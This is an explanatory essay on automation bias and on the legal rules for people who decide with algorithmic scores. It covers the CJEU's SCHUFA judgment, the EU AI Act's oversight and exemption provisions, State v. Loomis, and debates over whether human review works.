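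People may defer to these tools as well. A reflection machine might ask about the wrong thing or have biases of its own. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the risk is smaller because the machine asks questions and does not supply facts. This is only partly convincing. If the machine asks a doctor about two unusual diseases, she may feel that she has been thorough and never consider a third, so its questions can cause omission errors even when they contain no false information. Defeaters have the same weakness as the traffic light, because a user may take the absence of a signal to mean the output is sound.

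The proposal is a philosophical argument, and the experiments offer only indirect evidence for it. *Engaging with AI* suggests that reflective questions made people more critical of the AI's suggestions, and Li's diabetes experiment is consistent with this. But Skitka's students did no better when the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction. A prompt that appears every time contains no information about the particular case, and people soon learn to click past it.

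Friction is therefore more likely to work if it is rare and specific. Suppose a lender processes 1,000 applications a week, and its tool is unreliable for the 60 from gig workers. A three-minute check on every application takes 50 hours a week, while checking only those 60 takes three hours. If the tool wrongly labels 15 of the 60 as high risk and makes 10 such mistakes among the other 940, the shorter check still covers 15 of the 25 mistakes. To know where its tool is weak, the lender needs records of how it performs for different groups. The lender also has to review some of the other 940 now and then, because targeted checks cover only weaknesses that someone has already found.

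## What the law requires of people who decide with a score

When a score affects whether someone gets a loan or goes to prison, the law may limit how far staff can rely on it. The requirements of European data-protection law depend largely on how heavily the decision rests on the score, while those of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, depend more on what the tool is for. In the United States, the best-known ruling allowed a judge to use a risk score at sentencing as long as written cautions came with it.

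### When a credit score is itself a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, known in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which facts it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the law.

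Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are forbidden unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

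In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the argument by the credit agency SCHUFA that it only supplied information. It reasoned that loan applicants would otherwise be left without an explanation of their scores, since SCHUFA would not have to provide one and lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates them.

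The judgment left open whether SCHUFA's scores were legal. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law authorised them, which it seriously doubted because the relevant law covered the use of scores but not their production.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many risks are similar whether or not a person signs off on the computer's output. The person may lack the time or skill to do more than rubber-stamp it, or may follow it to avoid responsibility. The SCHUFA judgment deals with part of this problem, since a bank employee's signature no longer exempts the credit agency from Article 22. But the court's argument about a gap in legal protection depends on there being three parties. If a council calculates its own score and its own caseworker signs the decision, the council has all the information,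 so it is less clear that the same reasoning applies.

### Proving that a lender draws strongly on a score

The CJEU did not define how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. A commentary on Mondaq raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice and how anyone would recognise it.

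A high refusal rate among people with low scores is weak evidence, because they often have unpaid debts and a careful loan officer might refuse most of them without seeing the score. Suppose two banks each set a minimum score of 50 and each receive 1,000 applications from people below it.

| Applicants | Refused by bank A | Refused by bank B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 who score below 50 | 950 | 950 |
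| The 50 who score 48 or 49 | 48 | 31 |
| Another 50 who score 50 or 51 | 10 | 29 |

Both banks refuse 95% of low scorers. But at bank A, the refusal rate jumps from 20% just above the cut-off to 96% just below it. These applicants are only a point or two apart and nearly the same, so bank A is following the score. Bank B treats applicants just above and just below the cut-off almost alike, so its cut-off has little effect. Its officers might still be relying on the score, becoming a little stricter with each point it drops. An investigator could test this by giving them identical files with different scores.

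OQ could not have done any of this with one refusal letter. SCHUFA has the scores but may not know what each lender decided, so only the lender is sure to have both. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, which may help a court demand evidence. But here SCHUFA's compliance is in doubt, and the records belong to the lenders. The same score could also count as a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and as mere information when SCHUFA sends it to another.

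The test may also miss a lot of influence. Kentucky's judges followed the recommendation to release in only about half of cases, far from "almost all", but it still changed the outcome for many defendants.

### Who must do what under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that assess creditworthiness and many that police and courts use to assess people. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems and mentions automation bias by name.

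The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build in safeguards or specify ones for its customers to put in place. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the deployer, such as the bank that uses the system, must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article places a duty on the loan officer personally.

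Knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily make people less biased. Suppose the provider adds a page on automation bias to its manual, and the bank gives its loan officers a short course and a quiz. Afterwards the officers can all define the term, but they still refuse every applicant with a low score. The provider and the bank have arguably met the Act's requirement on awareness without helping the applicants. General warnings also had limited effects in experiments.

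The other parts of Article 14 are more useful. An officer who understands the system's limits may know that it is unreliable for gig workers, and so have a reason to doubt a gig worker's score. Because the article requires effective oversight, a court might also decide that a quiz is not enough. But Article 14 sets no limit on the share of wrong outputs that staff may accept, and does not itself require anyone to measure that share. It also mentions over-reliance on a system but not algorithm aversion.

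The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, did not change Articles 14 and 26 but weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

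### Which scores the Act covers, and from when

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some systems from the high-risk duties if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of a few limited kinds of work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a person's assessment. Software that sorts loan applications by language might qualify.

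A credit score can't qualify, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their finances, health or behaviour. If a bank used credit scores only to decide which files to read first, and never to refuse anyone, the provider would still have the same duties as if the bank refused every low scorer automatically. This rule spares regulators from having to prove how strongly staff rely on the score, though it may seem excessive for a careful bank. It also makes sense because staff who start by using a score to sort files can easily end up using it to decide them.

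A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before it sells the system, and must register it in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasons. The EU simplified the registration in 2026 but kept both requirements. Providers still have to work out what "materially influencing" means. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

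Article 5 bans some uses outright, including predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of the person's character. Police could not use software that marks a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts. They may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as his fingerprints on a broken window. Spain's VioGén starts from a complaint about actual violence, so the ban probably doesn't apply to it. The word "solely" leaves room for the same argument as in Article 22, because a police force could add one weak fact to a profile and claim that the ban no longer applies. The ban concerns individuals, so it generally doesn't cover patrol maps.

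The ban has applied since February 2025, but most of the duties in this section do not apply yet. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and according to the National Law Review, it moved the date for high-risk uses such as credit assessment and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the delay covers the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers, so it includes Articles 6, 14 and 26. High-risk systems in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, and these may include some hospital alerts. The SCHUFA judgment already applies to credit agencies.

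### Written cautions in Wisconsin

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

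In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant, like OQ, objected that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give reasons for the sentence that do not depend on the score.

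The court also required every report containing the scores to include written cautions to the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders too high. The cautions also had to state that nobody had yet completed a study to check the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers had not designed it for sentencing.

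These cautions are sensible for a judge to know, but they are the same in every report, so they can't help her recognise which defendant's score is wrong. Wisconsin's court dealt with the secret formula by telling judges that it was secret, whereas the CJEU treated the missing explanation as a reason to extend people's rights against the company that had the information.

The rule about independent reasons is hard to enforce, although it looks stronger. Suppose a judge reads a file and is inclined to give two years. She then sees a high risk score and settles on four, citing the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. Both reasons are genuine and she doesn't mention the score, so an appeal court can't tell that the score added two years unless she wrote down a provisional sentence before seeing it.

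### Human review as cover for a flawed system

Some critics argue that requiring human review can make matters worse. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in a 2022 paper. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise flawed tools by giving a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, an agency can blame the caseworker who approved the output.

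The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has taken up much of this criticism in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper, which offers no legal interpretation, lists assumptions that often turn out to be false, such as the belief that reviewers have the authority to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change a category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

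In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when they differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume. This is not good evidence of automation bias in the psychological sense, because the staff may have doubted the notices but known that nobody wanted to hear it. Training them about automation bias would not have changed their targets.

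Reviewers may also have the wrong aims. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A human reviewer who shares the system's bias does little to help an applicant.

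Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the paper proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation would set up safeguards as if the tool made the decisions alone. This avoids some of the difficulty with "draws strongly", because nobody has to wait for proof of how much each employee defers. The proposal is only advice, however, and an organisation still has to admit that its staff rely heavily on the tool.

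Defenders of human review reply that these are failures of particular arrangements, which organisations can test and improve. The EDPS sets out a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who wants institutions to assume that reviewers may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate reviewers, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of how well the review works. People affected could challenge it in court. Airport security already has a method for such testing, in which software inserts fictional images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times, then shows screeners which ones they caught and missed.

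Testing for discrimination also requires data on ethnicity and other sensitive matters, which European law normally restricts. The 2026 amendment lets deployers use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A bank could use the data to check whether its officers act on low scores more readily for minority applicants, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

Critics and defenders agree more than they seem to, since Green also wants agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt a tool. They still disagree about what to compare the results with. Suppose caseworkers wrongly reject 60 of every 1,000 benefit claims. Their agency replaces them with a tool that wrongly rejects 100, and reviewers catch 30 of those mistakes. A defender can say that review reduced the tool's errors from 100 to 70. A critic can answer that the agency would never have bought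 the tool without the promise of human review, and that claimants now suffer ten more wrongful rejections per 1,000 claims than before. Both are right about the numbers, so a test of human review should also compare the results with those of the procedure the tool replaced, and the agency has to be willing to go back to that procedure.
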